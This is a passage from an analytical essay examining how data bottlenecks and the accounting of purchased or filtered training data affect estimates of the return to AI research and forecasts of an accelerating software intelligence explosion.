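Davidson also accepts that if much of the measured progress came from data, forecasts that extrapolate it, including his own, may have been too aggressive. So far, developers have improved data mostly by extracting what people already know. They filter out bad pages, pay experts for demonstrations, and turn existing software into exercises. Once models are better than the experts, they will have to create better examples than any that exist, which takes more thinking and compute. New techniques also lack the millions of tutorials and code samples that teach today's models about older ones.

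Davidson expects data bottlenecks to slow progress but not to prevent it from accelerating. In Forethought's example, going from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI takes 4 months without the bottleneck, and going from there to superintelligence takes 1 month. With the bottleneck, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so each takes 50% longer, but the second is still much faster than the first. Davidson would be surprised if data bottlenecks made the whole process take more than twice as long.

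The two-term equation shows what that judgment requires. If better data accounted for two thirds of past progress and data now improves at a fraction x of its old pace, a given gain in efficiency takes 1 / (1/3 + 2x/3) times as long. At half the old pace, it takes 1.5 times as long, as in Davidson's example. For the gain to take at most twice as long, data must keep improving at a quarter of its old pace or faster. If data stops improving, the gain takes three times as long. If better data accounted for 11% of past progress, even a complete stop would add only 12% to the time.

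Some evidence favours a small effect. Davidson notes that developers have been approaching the human ceiling in many areas for some time, and software progress may not have slowed in those areas. But buying demonstrations from better and better experts is different from exceeding all of them, so the effect may not have been tested yet.

### Biased estimates of the return to research

Whether progress would accelerate without more compute depends on the return to research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest models, progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement in AI then adds enough research effort to produce the next one faster. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

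Cunningham and colleagues show that r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort when both rates are steady. They cite estimates that the staff of leading developers grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year. If effort grew 2.5× a year and efficiency grew 3×, r is ln 3 / ln 2.5, or about 1.2.

This calculation credits the whole gain to research effort. Suppose a developer keeps its research staff and experiments the same but buys twice as many worked solutions from experts, and its models improve. The calculation then shows more progress for the same research effort, so the researchers appear more productive than they were. An automated researcher can't reproduce that gain by doing more research, because it came from the experts' solutions.

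The table shows how much this could matter, again assuming that effort grows 2.5× a year. The last column uses Ho's guess of 10× a year for all of training.

| Part of the gain that research effort didn't cause | r if efficiency grew 3× a year | r if it grew 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.20 | 2.51 |
| 11% | 1.07 | 2.24 |
| one third | 0.80 | 1.68 |
| two thirds | 0.40 | 0.84 |

At 3× a year, r falls below 1 once more than a sixth of the gain comes from something other than research effort. The last row is an extreme case because it treats the entire two-thirds data share as bought or found. Much of that share came from filters, mixtures and rewriting methods that researchers devised.

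Gains from filtering a finite crawl cause a different error. Research effort did produce them, so the estimate of r can be right for the past but too high once developers have used up those gains.

The natural correction for purchased data is to count spending on it as part of research effort. If data made up 20% of research spending and grew 4× a year while everything else grew 2.5× (invented figures), r would fall from 1.20 to 1.09. The correction is fairly small because it assumes that developers can keep buying more data. If the supply of experts can't grow as fast as the supply of automated researchers, the shortage of experts would slow progress much more than this correction implies.

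Other errors affect r. Ho argues that existing models overstate the role of research effort because they ignore gains from scaling up training compute. Davidson says that if progress would have been half as fast with fixed compute, r should be half as large, which could well prevent an explosion. But he also says r would be higher if data has been getting steadily harder to improve as it approached the human ceiling, because past growth rates would already include a drag that would end once AI passed the ceiling. He considers this less likely than a single slowdown at the ceiling.

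Two current models of how AI might speed up its own development count data gains as part of software progress. AI Futures (2025) writes that its model "implicitly assumes" that progress in data is proportional to algorithmic progress. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, moved his own median forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because of data bottlenecks that the model leaves out. Cunningham and colleagues treat data as a separate input to AI capabilities, and they measure research effort by researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. But they take efficiency growth from studies such as Ho's, which include gains from better data. Their estimate of r can therefore include data gains in the numerator without counting data spending in the denominator.

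Cunningham and colleagues also mention an argument that data won't become a bottleneck, based on Ho and colleagues' finding that most progress acted like an increase in the amount of data. That finding was statistically weak, and if the apparent increase came from better text, the finding would instead suggest that progress depends heavily on data.

The choice of r affects their main result. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%. In their formula, the 15% threshold is inversely proportional to r. If a third of the past efficiency gain came from something other than research effort, the threshold rises to about 22%, and if two thirds did, it rises to 45%. The actual figure has been increasing,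 so a higher threshold would delay self-sustaining acceleration but not rule it out.

Better accounts of data spending would narrow this range, but hardly any exist. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish their spending and suggest that figures from vendors such as Surge AI and Scale AI could provide partial estimates. Vendor revenue is an imperfect substitute because, as Davidson notes, it includes margins, ordinary crowdwork and sales to customers other than AI developers. It also excludes developers' internal spending. Transformer cites guesses that generating data takes around 20% of developers' compute, though some of that is probably already counted as compute for experiments.
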